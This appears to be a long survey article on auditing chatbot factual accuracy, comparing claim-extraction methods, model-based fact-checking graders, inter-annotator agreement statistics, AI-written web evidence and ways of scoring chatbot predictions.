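One study ran four extractors, all using GPT-4o, on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot. One of the extractors, DnD, uses a single prompt to split sentences into claims and rewrite those claims so they can be understood out of context.

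| Extractor | Claims extracted | Claims the source entails | Verifiable details captured | Unverifiable details kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |

Claimify has the best balance, though its inventors also designed the tests. VeriScore rarely extracts anything it shouldn't, but it misses nearly half of the verifiable details. DnD misses fewer details but extracts more that it shouldn't. About 11% of its claims go beyond what the source said, which would worry an auditor most. If half of those were false, they would add more than five percentage points to the model's measured error rate. OpenAI reported a rate of only 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking, so in an audit of a similar model, the extractor would cause more of the measured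 errors than the model itself.

People also find it hard to identify factual claims. Three annotators marked which of 6,490 sentences contained one. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was only 0.44 in the first practice round and rose to 0.72 by the end. Bulleted lists, which are common in chatbot replies, are especially difficult. "Investing in renewable energy sources" could be advice or a report of what a company has done, and the line that would show which may be too far up the list to be included in the text given to the extractor.

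An extractor can also hide a model's errors by correcting them. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) gives the example of a biography that states the wrong birth date for the actor Lanny Flaherty. If the extractor writes down the right date instead, the fact-checker approves the claim and the audit misses the error. To prevent this, *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses a prompt that requires the extractor to copy each claim exactly, even if it looks wrong or contradicts another. This requirement conflicts with decontextualization, because replacing a claim's pronouns changes its wording. A sensible compromise is to store the original sentence beside each rewritten claim and have someone compare a sample of the pairs.

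Huang adds a test for overlap. Group the extracted claims into clusters, so that a claim joins another if either one entails the other, and let P(C) be the share of claims in cluster C. The measure is the entropy of the clusters:

H = −Σ P(C) log P(C)

The four Longwood House claims form one cluster, so P(C) = 1 and H = 0. Four independent claims would form four clusters of one claim each, so P(C) would be 1/4 for each cluster and H would be log 4, or about 1.39. A low H for a long list of claims means the extractor is counting the same fact repeatedly.

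Whether a claim stands alone is hard to judge by eye. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "John Smith supports government regulations", which looks complete. But Smith said this on a podcast about electric vehicles, and a search might find him opposing regulation of something else. In their test, a model writes the fullest possible version of the claim, with all the missing context. A fact-checker searches for evidence on both versions, and the missing context counts as a fault if the verdict changes. In the grant example, a checker working in December might find that the fund now pays $15,000 and mark the undated claim as false, even though the claim is true with its date attached.

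Adding context changed the verdict on 11.5% to 13.5% of claims, depending on the extractor and the search engine. Some of these changes are probably noise, because two searches often return different pages. Claimify did slightly better than the others.

Some of the missing context is in the user's message. *JointCQ* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats the question as part of the source text because many answers only make sense alongside it. It also trains a model to write a search query for each claim. Searching with the claims themselves instead lowered the F1 score for detecting false claims by 4.82 points (F1 accounts for both missed errors and false alarms). With separate queries, a claim can include all its dates and conditions without making the search worse.

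### How finely to split

A sentence like "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments" is awkward for every method so far. Reducing it to "France has a population of 64.5 million" drops the conditions that make the figure right. VeriScore keeps the sentence whole, so a wrong year makes the entire claim false. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) separates the base statement from its qualifiers, here the year and the exclusion, and counts each as one unit. A wrong year then makes only one of the three units false.

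On 157 ChatGPT biographies whose facts people had already checked, TriQua's scores differed from the human ones by 7.9 to 8.5 percentage points on average, depending on the model that ran it, compared with 8.7 to 9.0 for VeriScore. The gain is less than one point, and this test also used biographies. In an audit, partial credit can also understate how much an error matters. If the assistant tells the applicant that the fund accepts applications until 31 March when the deadline is 1 March, TriQua would give the claim half marks, but the applicant would still miss the deadline. TriQua is more useful for recording which detail was wrong.

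*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) splits text less, checking each sentence whole unless it is complicated. The system draws a graph of the people, places and things in the sentence and links those that the sentence connects. It checks the links separately only if two items are more than three links apart or the graph has disconnected pieces. On 2,468 sentences that all the systems in the comparison had covered, ElementCheck reached 57.1% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported, refuted and undecidable sentences), compared with 51.8% for VeriScore. The two systems were about equal when refuted and undecidable sentences were merged into one category, so ElementCheck's advantage lies in telling those two apart. ElementCheck also made fewer checks per response, averaging 17.5 sentences, while VeriScore checked 33.6 claims and SAFE 94.

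In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to split text into claims. The model finds the verifiable part of a sentence, rewrites it to make sense out of context, notes relationships such as cause or attribution, and then writes out the claims. The step for relationships might have preserved the "so" in the grant example. They used reinforcement learning, rewarding splits that led a fact-checking model to the right verdict and satisfied a quality checklist. Verdicts based on the model's claims averaged an F1 score of 71.8% across six test settings, compared with 69.8% for VeriScore's prompt and 65.5% for FActScore's. The model produced 8.1 claims per input, while FActScore's prompt produced 22.9.

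When the researchers rewarded correct verdicts alone, without the checklist, the model made fewer, coarser claims, and its verdicts on a dataset unlike its training data were worse than before training (64.9% against 68.6%). Very coarse claims can hide nearly all errors. A rival method that averaged 1.7 claims per input caught only 8% of the unsupported responses in a set of long Copilot answers.

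No method did well on those Copilot answers, though. Balanced accuracy ranged from 50% to 56%, and guessing would give 50%. The Copilot answers are the closest match in these experiments to the long replies people get from a chatbot, so the gains elsewhere may not carry over. It may also be best not to split short claims. When Liu and colleagues gave two models short claims with the relevant evidence, the models scored 86.2% and 87.6% without splitting, against 85.9% and 83.5% with TriQua.

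### Two extractors, one set of conversations

*WildClaims* provides the best evidence on how claim extraction works on ordinary conversations. Joko and colleagues took English conversations from WildChat, removed those about mathematics or coding (about a fifth), and sampled 3,000 of the rest. These contained 7,587 replies, averaging 219 words. They ran two extractors on every reply, both using GPT-4.1 with access to the conversation so far. One uses a simple prompt by Huo and colleagues that asks for self-contained facts, and the other is VeriScore's.

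| | Huo's extractor | VeriScore's extractor |
|---|---|---|
| Claims found | 31,108 | 90,797 |
| Claims per reply | 4.1 | 12.0 |
| Conversations with at least one claim | 45.1% | 79.0% |
| Sampled claims that people judged check-worthy | 40% | 64% |
| Agreement between the two judges (kappa) | 0.672 | 0.580 |
| Conversations with a check-worthy claim, cautious estimate | 18% | 51% |
| Conversations with a check-worthy claim, automatic classifiers | 32% to 41% | 64% to 76% |

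The human judgments cover 100 claims per extractor. Two of the researchers labelled each claim, and a third broke ties. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so a kappa of 0.580 means two people who had worked on the same definition still often disagreed about what was worth checking.

Joko and colleagues calculated the cautious estimate by multiplying the share of conversations containing any claim by the share of claims that people found check-worthy. For Huo's extractor, that is 45.1% × 40%, or 18%. This treats each conversation as containing a single claim, so the true figure is probably higher. The less cautious estimates come from two classifier prompts. One marked 34% of the claims from Huo's extractor as check-worthy, and the other marked 69%.

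The highest figure, 76%, comes from counting a claim as check-worthy if either classifier labels it so. Joko and colleagues preferred this rule because it agreed best with the human labels. But it accepted 92% of the claims from VeriScore's extractor, while people accepted 64%. Only 79% of the conversations contained any claim, so the filter removed very few of them, and the 76% is closer to the share of conversations with any factual claim. Even the conservative estimate of 51% is well above the 33.5% of user turns that sought information. Among replies to creative-writing requests, 41% or 58% contained a check-worthy claim, depending on the extractor.

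VeriScore's extractor found almost three times as many claims as the other extractor here, but the fewest of the four in the Copilot test. Whether an extractor is strict or generous therefore depends on the text and on which extractor it is compared with. The count also depends heavily on instructions that a designer may have chosen for convenience. The prompt in *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) includes the line "Prefer recall over precision", which favours long lists. *RankJudge* (2026) aims for one to five claims per turn. *Decomposed Entailment* caps the list at ten claims, however long the reply, so it would leave out some claims from the average *WildClaims* reply if VeriScore's count is right.

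A threefold difference in the number of claims can change an error rate in either direction. Suppose that 10% of the 31,108 claims from Huo's extractor are false, which is about 3,111. Suppose also that VeriScore's list contains all of these claims plus another 59,689. The error rate on the longer list depends on the extra claims:

| Share of the extra claims that are false | Error rate on the longer list |
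|---|---|
| 0% | 3.4% |
| 10% | 10.0% |
| 20% | 16.6% |

The same replies could look three times as reliable or considerably worse. Nobody knows which row is closest, because Joko and colleagues did not check whether the claims were true. Human judges found more of VeriScore's claims worth checking, which is evidence against assuming that the extra claims are trivia and therefore mostly true. An error rate per claim therefore means little unless the auditor also publishes the extractor, its prompt and the model that ran it. Comparing results between models or between years requires using the same extractor, unchanged.

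### Which claims are the model's own

A reply can contain statements that the model isn't asserting, and none of these extractors has a complete rule for excluding them. A workable rule would take the listener's point of view, as Evans and colleagues do for ambiguous sentences. It would count a statement as the model's assertion if an ordinary user, reading the reply in its conversation, would think the model was presenting it as true of the real world. The auditor should also record whether each statement came from the model, the user or a document the model was quoting.

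Most sentences in fiction fail this test, but some pass. One WildChat user asked how 14th-century English knights and samurai would realistically deal with each other, given what is known of both countries. The reply described the samurai's unwritten Bushido code. The meeting is imaginary, but the user would reasonably take the code as history, so the model has asserted that samurai of the time had one. Role play works the same way. An assistant playing a pharmacist might mention twenty years of experience as part of the scene, but if it states the maximum daily dose of a painkiller, the user may rely on that figure.

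Text that a model writes in the user's voice often mixes the model's own claims about the world with claims about the user. In the freelancer's profile from *WildClaims*, the model wrote that "my" expertise included market research with LinkedIn Sales Navigator. This implies that the tool is good for market research, which is the model's own claim and which anyone can look up. It also says that the freelancer, a private person, has this expertise. If the freelancer had said so, the model was only passing it on. But the request, as shown in *WildClaims*, contained only a link to the existing profile, so unless the model could open the link, it invented the expertise. An auditor could discover this by comparing the draft with the user's messages, but not by searching for the claim.

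Models also repeat what users tell them. If the applicant writes that the fund began in 2019 and the reply opens with "Since the fund began in 2019", the claim came from the user. *Selective Forgetting* (2026) describes a memory system for AI agents, and the system's extractor makes roughly the right distinction. It labels each turn by speaker and separates facts about the user that the assistant mentions or confirms from the assistant's own factual claims. An audit should keep the claims a model repeats from users, because they can show that it goes along with users' mistakes, but report them separately so that the model isn't blamed for what its users believe. An audit that follows Xu and colleagues in treating the question as part of the source needs care, because the extractor could list a premise from the question as something the model said.

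Presuppositions are claims that a sentence takes for granted. "When the Alder Fund raised its ceiling last year, applications doubled" presupposes that the ceiling went up, and it would still do so if "doubled" were changed to "did not double". Extractors differ on whether to include such claims. The prompt in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) forbids inferring anything unstated. *CIG* (2026), a study of group discussions between people, also extracts "salient implicit claims a listener would confidently infer". The broader approach is better for presuppositions because the user comes away believing that the ceiling rose. The auditor can mark these claims as inferred, much as Claimify does with its brackets.

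Extracted claims need to keep their hedges. "Decisions usually take six weeks" can be true even if one applicant waited eight, but without "usually" that wait would refute it. Without "likely", the March prediction loses the only sign of how confident the model was, which the audit needs in order to score the prediction later. The prompt in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* keeps uncertainty and negation, and counts predictions as claims. The one in *RankJudge* instructs the extractor to ignore hedges, most claims that something is absent, and remarks in which the assistant judges another statement. These choices suit *RankJudge*'s purpose of checking replies against a reference document. In an audit, they would discard "the fund doesn't charge a fee", which matters to applicants, and "that earlier answer was wrong", which shows the model correcting itself.

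Misleading omissions and emphasis are the hardest to extract, because no sentence in the reply states the false impression they create. Suppose the Alder Fund requires applicants to match every dollar with their own money, and the assistant leaves this out. All five claims in its reply could be true, and the applicant would still be badly misled. An extractor with the *CIG* prompt might list "the applicant can receive $10,000 without contributing anything", but reasonable people would disagree about whether the reply implied that. Logging such cases separately from the error rate is safer, with a note of the missing fact and whether the model had seen it. If the tool calls show that the assistant opened the fund's page, and the page stated the matching requirement, the transcript contains evidence that a list of claims would miss.

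## Checking factual claims

Suppose that in December a grader has to check the claim "The Alder Fund pays up to $10,000 as of 12 February 2026". It turns the claim into a search query, such as "Alder Fund maximum grant February 2026" (a later section covers how queries can leak private details). The search returns the fund's site, which now gives $15,000, a news article from January, which gives $10,000, and an undated directory, which gives $8,000. The fund is the best authority on its own grants, but its page shows the December figure. The article is closest to the claim's date. A careful grader would look for an archived copy of the fund's page, or for the date the maximum rose, before answering true, false or unsure.

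Most of the difficulty in checking a claim is in finding and weighing evidence. A model grader does about as well as a person when it only has to compare a short answer with a known correct one. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash and two human annotators judged 400 such answers, and each pair of judges agreed with a kappa of at least 0.93.

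Auditors rarely have a known correct answer to compare a claim with. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, extracted 1,913 claims from chatbot answers to questions about rumours on Japanese social media. Three annotators checked each claim against web pages, and six models then judged the same claims as supported, refuted or undecidable. The models' F1 scores, averaged over the three verdicts, ranged from 0.69 to 0.77 when they were given the deciding passage, and from 0.46 to 0.71 when they had to find it among up to ten pages. The human checking cost about $7.50 per claim. Checking the 121,905 claims that Joko and colleagues extracted would cost over $900,000 at that price, so a large audit has to rely on model graders.

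### OpenAI's two procedures

To measure GPT-5's production error rates, OpenAI used a model with web access that extracts the claims in each answer and marks major and minor errors. For questions from two public benchmarks, OpenAI used a different procedure and published the full instructions.

In the public procedure, the model o3 lists every claim about the real world that is relevant to the question. It leaves out fiction and repetition, and rewrites each claim as a sentence that stands alone. Other instances of o3 then receive the claims in batches of ten, along with the original question and answer. They must search the web one to three times per claim. They mark each claim true, false or unsure, and record their reasoning, links and the relevant excerpts.

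A claim does not count as an error if the evidence contradicts it but not the answer it came from. This instruction guards against mistakes in the first step, when claims are listed. For example, an answer might say that a fund pays up to $10,000 "to schools", and the list might leave out "to schools". A page showing that hospitals can get $20,000 would then contradict the listed claim but not the model's answer.

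The grader must see the whole answer to apply this rule, but seeing it makes some models more likely to label a claim as supported. When Niwa and colleagues added the question and answer to the deciding passage, the share of claims that one small Japanese model labeled as supported rose from 54% to 93%, even though they had told it to use the answer only to work out what the claim referred to. All four small models they tested got much worse. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 were affected much less, so the rule is probably safe with a strong grader, though an auditor should test this first.

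Batching can also make a grader less accurate. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) built a grader for long research reports that correctly judged 83.4% of claims when it checked them singly and 76.3% when it checked related claims in groups of ten. Grouping cut the cost per claim from $1.16 to $0.21. Nearly all the extra mistakes were approvals of unsupported claims. Of the claims the grader approved, 85.7% were supported when it checked them singly, but only 76.4% when it checked them in groups. An audit that lost accuracy in this way would report too few errors. OpenAI's grader is a different model working on easier text, so its loss of accuracy may be smaller.

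### What 75% agreement means

The first grader, used for production-like prompts, is the one that had the 75% agreement with human reviewers mentioned in the first section. OpenAI concluded that it was fit for use because, when it disagreed with the reviewers, it tended to catch more real errors than they did.

How good 75% is depends on how many claims each side called false, which OpenAI did not report. Kappa corrects for this:

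κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If the grader and the humans each called half of the claims false, pₑ is 0.5 and κ is 0.5, which is moderate agreement. If each called 15% false, pₑ is 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745 and κ is 0.02, so the grader would have done barely better than someone who marked 15% of the claims false at random.

Raw agreement between graders can be much higher than agreement corrected for chance. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026), two annotators with degrees in the field agreed on 73% of claims in the arts and humanities, but their kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.06. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 models as graders and found that raw agreement overstated chance-corrected agreement by 33 to 41 percentage points for every model.

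OpenAI's sample was probably not that lopsided. OpenAI's account suggests that most of the disagreements were claims that only the grader rejected as false. If so, those claims made up more than 12.5% of the sample, and the grader must have rejected others that the humans also rejected. No model in OpenAI's production chart had an error rate above 12.9%, so the sample probably contained a larger share of rejected claims than ordinary traffic does. That would make 75% agreement more impressive, but this is a guess, because OpenAI did not publish a kappa.

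OpenAI's conclusion about the disagreements is plausible. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in their own fields. Among these they hid claims whose correct verdict was already known, most of which contained a planted error. Working alone, the specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. After three rounds of auditing the verdicts and reasons of successive AI graders, they judged 90.9% correctly. In one round, specialist and grader initially disagreed on 44% of the hidden claims, and the grader was right in 63% of those cases.

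So people are a poor gold standard when they work alone, and a grader can be more accurate. But reviewing only the disagreements misses any mistake that the grader and the person share. In that same round, the grader and the person were both wrong on 11.2% of the hidden claims, and the specialists corrected none of these.

OpenAI's grader and the humans disagreed on 25% of claims. If the grader was also right in 63% of its disagreements, or about 16 of those 25 percentage points, its accuracy was at most 91%, and lower if it and the humans made some of the same mistakes. A grader that misjudges 9% of claims gives only a rough measure of a 4.5% error rate (a later section shows how to correct for this). OpenAI also does not say whether the staff who inspected the disagreements knew which verdict was the grader's, and the links and reasons attached to a verdict may make it look better than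 it is.

An auditor could run a stronger test with little extra work by hiding claims with known answers among the real ones, having reviewers inspect a sample of agreements as well as the disagreements, and removing the labels that show who gave each verdict.

### Newer validations

More recent graders match human verdicts more often. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) built a grader that runs up to five rounds of searches and can open full web pages and PDFs. Two postgraduates spent about ten hours checking a little over 120 claims from answers to research questions. The grader matched their joint verdict on whether a source supported the claim 87.9% of the time, compared with 84.9% for an OpenAI model with web search and 81.8% for the older SAFE method. The postgraduates agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

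SAFE does worse partly because it reads only the excerpts a search engine shows. It can reject a true claim because the evidence is in a footnote, or accept a false one because an excerpt is vague. But the sample is small, and the gap between the two best graders is only about four claims.

*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) handled chance agreement well by sampling equal numbers of claims that the grader, Gemini 3 Flash, had called supported and unsupported, which fixes chance agreement at 50%. Gemini agreed with one annotator on 90.2% of claims and with another on 95.0%, giving kappas of about 0.80 and 0.90. A second grader, GPT-5.2, rejected 12 claims that the first annotator had accepted. The researchers think it applied their rule against overstated claims more strictly than the annotator did.

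These results may not carry over to ordinary conversations. Fan and colleagues instructed the models to cite a source for every factual statement, which gives a grader a starting point, but a grant application has no such citations. Given the right page, GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 matched the human verdict on only about 74% of Niwa and colleagues' claims, though they had three verdicts to choose from. All six models were more accurate on supplementary claims than on those that directly answered the question (77% against 67% for Sonnet 5), which is mildly good news for an audit of claims made in passing.

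It is hard to tell whether OpenAI's own grader has improved as much. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI does not always properly explain in the GPT-6 Astra system card how it ran its evaluations.

People also disagree fairly often when they check claims, which limits how closely an automated checker can be expected to match their labels. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two of the researchers labelled 300 claims using the same search results and agreed on roughly 78% to 84% of their judgments (kappa 0.50 to 0.64).

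### Claims without a plain answer

Some of this disagreement arises because the claims are ambiguous. In *FECT*, Shin, Matharu and colleagues (2025) had annotators check an AI system's statements about customer service calls. Without guidance, two annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.28. A detailed guideline raised it to 0.58, and it reached 0.82 only after the researchers removed the ambiguous claims. Removing them is reasonable for a benchmark, but it would change what an audit measures. Auditors instead need rules for handling ambiguous claims, and should set them before anyone sees the verdicts. The table shows six common causes of ambiguity.

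| Cause | Example | Workable rule |
|---|---|---|
| The date at which the claim must hold | The fund pays up to $10,000 | Judge it as of the day of the conversation, unless it names another date |
| A vague quantity | Decisions usually take six weeks | Choose a range before searching, such as "more than half take five to seven weeks" |
| A disputed definition | It is the country's largest rural fund | Use the meaning an ordinary reader would assume. If there are several, call the claim false only if it fails on all of them |
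| Conflicting sources | The fund's site says it began in 2019, a newspaper says 2018 | Prefer the source that addresses the claim most directly and fits its date. If neither is better, answer "unsure" |
| Absence of evidence | The fund has never withdrawn a grant | Answer "unsure", unless a complete record exists that would show otherwise |
| A private fact about the user | You have years of fundraising experience | Check it against the user's own messages and files. If they don't settle it, record it as uncheckable |

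The rule about dates can be hard to apply. Niwa and colleagues judged that the answers to 46% of their questions could change over time, so they tied each verdict to the date they collected the evidence. An auditor of old transcripts has to reconstruct the evidence available at an earlier date, often from archived pages. Telling the grader the date is also not enough, since it made a significant difference for only three of the six models Niwa and colleagues tested.

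Any range for "usually" is somewhat arbitrary, so the auditor should also report how many verdicts would change with a wider one. The fund called "largest" might lead in money but not in the number of grants. An ordinary reader might understand the word either way, so under the rule in the table the claim stands if the fund leads on either measure. This is lenient, but a stricter rule would penalise a model for using a definition that its reader would probably have accepted.

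When sources conflict, *CAAFC* (2026) compares how timely each piece of evidence is for the claim, how directly it addresses the claim and whether it contains all the necessary details. It then bases the verdict on the stronger piece alone. Language models and the majority of three annotators almost always chose the same piece (kappa 0.979), so the rule is clear enough to apply consistently, though they could have chosen the wrong piece together. The rule also stops a grader from deciding by the number of pages on each side, since several may have copied the same mistake.

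Fact-checkers often find no evidence either way. Niwa and colleagues' annotators could not settle 29% of the claims, although only two of the 1,913 had no candidate page at all. Another 9% were opinions or other statements that could not be true or false. If one annotator found a supporting or refuting passage and the other two found nothing, the verdict followed that passage, which makes sense because a search can fail for many reasons. Huang and colleagues found that graders that read only search excerpts often call a claim unsupported when the search fails. In an audit, this would count obscure but true claims as errors. A failed search does show that a claim is false, however, if a complete record would confirm the claim were it true. For example, the "Torture Act" in the mock Ontario lawsuit does not exist, because Canada publishes its statutes and no such act is among them.

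An outsider can't check most claims about the user, but the transcript settles some of them. In an example from Shin and colleagues, a customer wrote "That's great news!" on learning that a health plan covered their doctor, and annotators agreed that the customer was satisfied. They disagreed about whether another customer, who was "concerned" about a card that hadn't arrived, was frustrated. They also disagreed about why a customer who gave no reason had chosen a plan. A claim about a user's feelings or motives should therefore count as supported only if something the user wrote states or clearly implies it.

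### A hand-checked sample of real conversations

Ren and colleagues ran into many of these problems when they built AuthenHallu, the set of 400 real dialogues behind the 31.4% hallucination rate in the first section. The dialogues come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, whose conversations date from 2023, so the rate describes models in use that year. The models hallucinated most often on mathematics and on dates and times, in 60% of replies on each.

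Three annotators labelled the first 200 dialogues. Their agreement was moderate, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.591, and the lead annotator settled the disputes. One person then labelled the other 200 alone, so half the dataset has only one judgment per reply.

The researchers also asked six open models to find the hallucinations without web access. The table shows three of these models. The last column is calculated from the other two and gives the rate an audit would have reported if it had relied on the model.

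| Model | Share of hallucinations it caught | Share of its flags that were right | Share of all replies it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.9% | 62.0% | 14% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 64.5% | 63.3% | 32% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 72.1% | 53.9% | 42% |

Depending on the grader, the measured hallucination rate for the same 800 replies could have been less than half the rate from human labels, or a third higher. Qwen came within a percentage point of the human figure, but only because its 89 missed hallucinations and 94 false alarms happened to almost cancel out. A grader can therefore get the right rate on one dataset and still be wrong about more than a third of the replies it flags. Today's graders are far stronger and can search the web, so they should score better, but an auditor still needs to check individual verdicts as well as the total.

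### Graders that share the model's errors

Ren and colleagues also let groups of three or five models vote, and no group had a better F1 score than Qwen alone. The researchers attribute this to the models making the same mistakes. This is a serious problem for an audit because a grader that shares a false belief with the audited model will approve claims that express it.

Models share a lot of mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Using a grader from another company therefore helps less than one might hope.

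Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers to mark the others. The judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked their shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers as mistakes when its own answers were wrong. The same bias could have affected *HaluEval-Wild* (Zhu, Yang and Sun, 2024), an early benchmark of real user questions. It used GPT-4 both to write the reference answers, with the help of a search engine, and to judge other models against them. Experts who examined 20 of the reference answers found a hallucination in one. GPT-4-Turbo, which is closely related to the judge, scored best, although it may well have been the most accurate.

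In OpenAI's public procedure, o3 similarly graded its own answers as well as those of gpt-5-thinking. But a bias of the kind Kim and colleagues describe would raise o3's score and lower that of a more accurate successor, so it is unlikely to explain why gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3. OpenAI's graders also searched the web, whereas Kim and colleagues' models answered from memory. Searching should expose many shared false beliefs, though not a shared tendency to misread a source.

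Agreement among several graders is weaker evidence than it looks, because graders often make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten graders. If every pair had that correlation, averaging the ten verdicts would be about as informative as averaging those of roughly 3.5 independent graders (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21)). The correlation was higher among the most accurate graders. In up to 28% of the comparisons between two systems, one looked significantly better only if the researchers ignored the shared errors. They recommend estimating each grader's accuracy and shared errors on a small set of trusted examples, and using that set to choose the voting method before applying it to new data. For an audit, people would have to verify those examples with particular care, because adding graders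 doesn't remove the mistakes they share.

### Web evidence written by AI

Searching the web is less of a safeguard if language models wrote the pages. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, classified about 16% of the cited pages as AI-generated. Pangram can be wrong, and an AI-written page can be accurate, so this figure doesn't measure how much of the evidence is bad. But a grader that uses similar search tools will presumably find many of the same pages.

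Checking a model's claims against the web can be circular, because the model may have helped write the pages that confirm them. Suppose a popular model wrongly believes that the Alder Fund began in 2018, and three websites use it to write their guides to grants. A grader that checks the model's claim will find three pages that agree with it and seem independent. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, describe how this could get worse. AI-written pages first crowd out the variety of sources in search results, and then low-quality or deliberately misleading pages get in. When they planted misleading pages, a standard keyword-based ranking method exposed about 19% of the harmful content. Rankers based on language models suppressed more of it.

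A list of approved sources helps. Niwa and colleagues accepted only 1,397 web domains, including those of government bodies, universities, newspapers and listed companies. They excluded anonymous blogs, as well as two fact-checking sites whose published verdicts the models could have copied. Approving a domain doesn't guarantee that every page on it is reliable, though, and a newspaper or company may publish AI-written text too. A list drawn up in advance might also leave out a small grant fund's own website, which is the best source on its grants.

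The auditor is safer tracing all evidence to its origin and counting pages that copy one another as a single source. For a fixed fact such as the founding year, the auditor can also prefer a page archived before late 2022, when chatbots came into wide use. A page that old can't confirm what the fund paid in February 2026, so the best evidence for that claim is an archived copy of the fund's own terms.

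## Scoring predictions and expressed confidence

An auditor can't check a prediction on the day the model makes it, because there is no record of the outcome yet. In February, for example, the assistant told a grant applicant that "you'll likely hear by the end of March". To score this claim, an auditor has to decide what would make it true, wait to see what happens, and assign a probability to "likely".

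### Turning a remark into a question

Forecasting researchers work with questions that leave little room for argument. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, use the form "Will event E occur by resolution time s?" Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, also name the source that will settle each question. An auditor needs a threshold as well, because many events can half happen. For the March claim, the four parts might be:

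| Part | Choice |
|---|---|
| Event | The Alder Fund tells the user whether it will award the grant |
| Deadline | The end of 31 March 2026, where the user lives |
| Source | The fund's dated email or letter to the user |
| Threshold | A final yes or no. An acknowledgement or a place on a shortlist doesn't count |

Suppose the fund emails the user on 27 March to say that its panel is running late and will decide in April. The prediction was false if "hear" means getting a decision, but true if it means getting any news of the application, and both uses are ordinary. The context favours the first meaning here, because the assistant had just written that decisions usually take six weeks, but many remarks come with no such clue.

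In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2022 and 2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues describe a "clairvoyance test" for forecasting questions. A question passes if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it means. For example, they asked whether a country would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons, backed by at least one verifiable test explosion, rather than whether it would become a nuclear power. They also proposed rescoring the forecasts with different outcomes for questions whose wording people had complained about. An auditor can do the same with the March claim and report how much the overall score depends on how it is interpreted.

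As with ambiguous factual claims, the auditor should settle the wording before anyone looks up the outcome. It also helps if whoever looks up the outcome doesn't see the forecast, a rule Turtel and colleagues follow.

Transcripts have one advantage over most forecasting tests: the model wrote its prediction before the outcome existed. Researchers who test models on past events have to keep the models from seeing the answers. Chandak and colleagues avoid live search engines for this reason, since publishers may update an article after its stated date. But if auditors replay a February conversation in December, the model may have learned the outcome in training or may find it by searching. Predictions from replayed conversations are therefore safe to score only if the outcome was still undecided at the time of the replay.

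### Automating the questions

An audit could contain thousands of predictions, so models would have to write and resolve most of the questions. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. Their models used 2,500 news articles and company reports to propose 14,073 rough questions, which were too loosely worded to resolve. Other models searched the web and added precise criteria. A further set of models kept only the questions that they rated "great" for both quality and clarity and were very certain they could resolve. Removing duplicates left 1,499 questions.

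Three copies of a Gemini 3 Pro agent looked up each outcome, and Claude Opus 4.5 broke ties. An expert forecaster then resolved 100 of the questions by hand. The automatic verdict was wrong on four, including two it should have declared void. Allowing for the small sample, the researchers estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a plausible range of 1.6% to 9.8%. They also estimate that 3.9% of the questions were unanswerable, compared with about 8% on Metaculus, a forecasting site where people write the questions. Outside forecasters, however, accepted only about 75% of a sample of 149 questions, called 17% trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8% as flawed.

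These encouraging error rates cover only the 11% of rough questions that were kept. A system that builds a benchmark can replace a vague question, but an audit has to work with whatever the model told its users. If the audit discards nine predictions in ten, its score describes only the model's clearest ones. Chandak and colleagues also filtered heavily, rejecting 60% of the nearly 745,000 questions that a model had drawn from news articles, most often because the article didn't clearly settle the answer.

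*Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (Soru and Marshall, 2025) describes a closer parallel, a system that wrote 150 forecasts of its own on 15 topics in February 2024. About eight months later, an automatic checker marked each as happened, inconclusive or did not happen, and a manual review confirmed all 150 verdicts. But unlike an assistant helping with a grant application, the system was built to write forecasts with a stated timeframe.

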